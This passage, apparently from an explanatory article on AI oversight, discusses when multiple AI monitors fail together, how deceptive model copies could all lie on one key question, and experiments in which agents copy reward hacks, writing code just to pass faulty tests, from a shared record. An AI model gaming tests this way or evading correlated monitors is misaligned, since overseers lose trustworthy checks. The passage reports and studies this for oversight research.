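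Adding a thirteenth monitor, an ordinary program that compared the payment's details with the company's record, solved the problem for the attacks Zanolini measured. Zanolini concedes that if all three sources were structured records, three such programs would be enough and the task would need no AI. Most work that people want AI models to check, such as contracts or new code, has no fields that a simple program can compare.

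The study also shows that obvious signs of independence can be misleading. Joint failures under attack were strongly related to which source the monitors read, but hardly at all to their model family. They were also almost unrelated to which monitors had failed together without an attack, although such failures were rare. In a further test, which Zanolini did not preregister, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon approved frauds only when their own source was false. These three leading models, from three companies, would therefore all be wrong if they relied on the same false document.

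The choice of model family still matters for an overseer worried about deception. Zanolini's monitors were honest, and an outsider misled them. If a flaw in training makes a model deceptive, giving its copies different documents to read won't make them honest.

### Shared mistakes and coordinated deception

Most of these studies measured models or programs that were trying to be right. Five copies of one deceptive model could each answer 10,000 test questions correctly, showing no shared errors, and still all lie on the question that mattered. A low rate of shared errors is therefore no evidence that few models are deceptive.

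Models also make shared mistakes on hard problems, whereas deceptive models can choose which question to get wrong. They may even choose the same one without communicating, because they reason alike. He and Yu similarly point out that an estimate of e averaged over routine tasks becomes unreliable if an adversary can see how the validators were tested and then pick the tasks.

The measurements are still useful because if models from different companies often make the same unintentional mistakes, an overseer can't treat their answers as independent evidence, even when none of them is deceptive. It seems plausible that similar training could also produce similar hidden aims, but none of these studies tested that. Testing it would require training many models separately, under conditions that sometimes make them deceptive, and counting how often they became deceptive together.

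### Cheating that spreads between agents

Sumer Vaid's experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* measure something closer to misconduct, because the agents broke a rule against writing code just to pass a faulty test. When the shared record of teammates' work showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work.

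In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw these cheats in the record, 34% cheated too. One likely reason is that they learned from the record how to pass a test that no correct program could pass.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%. In a separate experiment with small teams, warnings worked much less well when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of these agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no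 label.

In such a team, f can grow from round to round, so a group that meets every threshold in the first round may fail them all by the fourth. All models that read the same record belong in one listed set. An overseer can prevent faults from spreading this way by collecting all the answers before any model sees another's work. This has little downside when the models only answer questions, but it is impossible for a team of agents that build on each other's code.

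This is not coordinated deception either, because the agents weren't hiding a long-term aim and their cheating was visible in their code. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In small-team experiments, though, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't.

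Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the effect varied a good deal between models. In a sister model, GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This gives some support to mixing models, since one resistant model on a team will report the problem. But the overseer may not know in advance which model is resistant. Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
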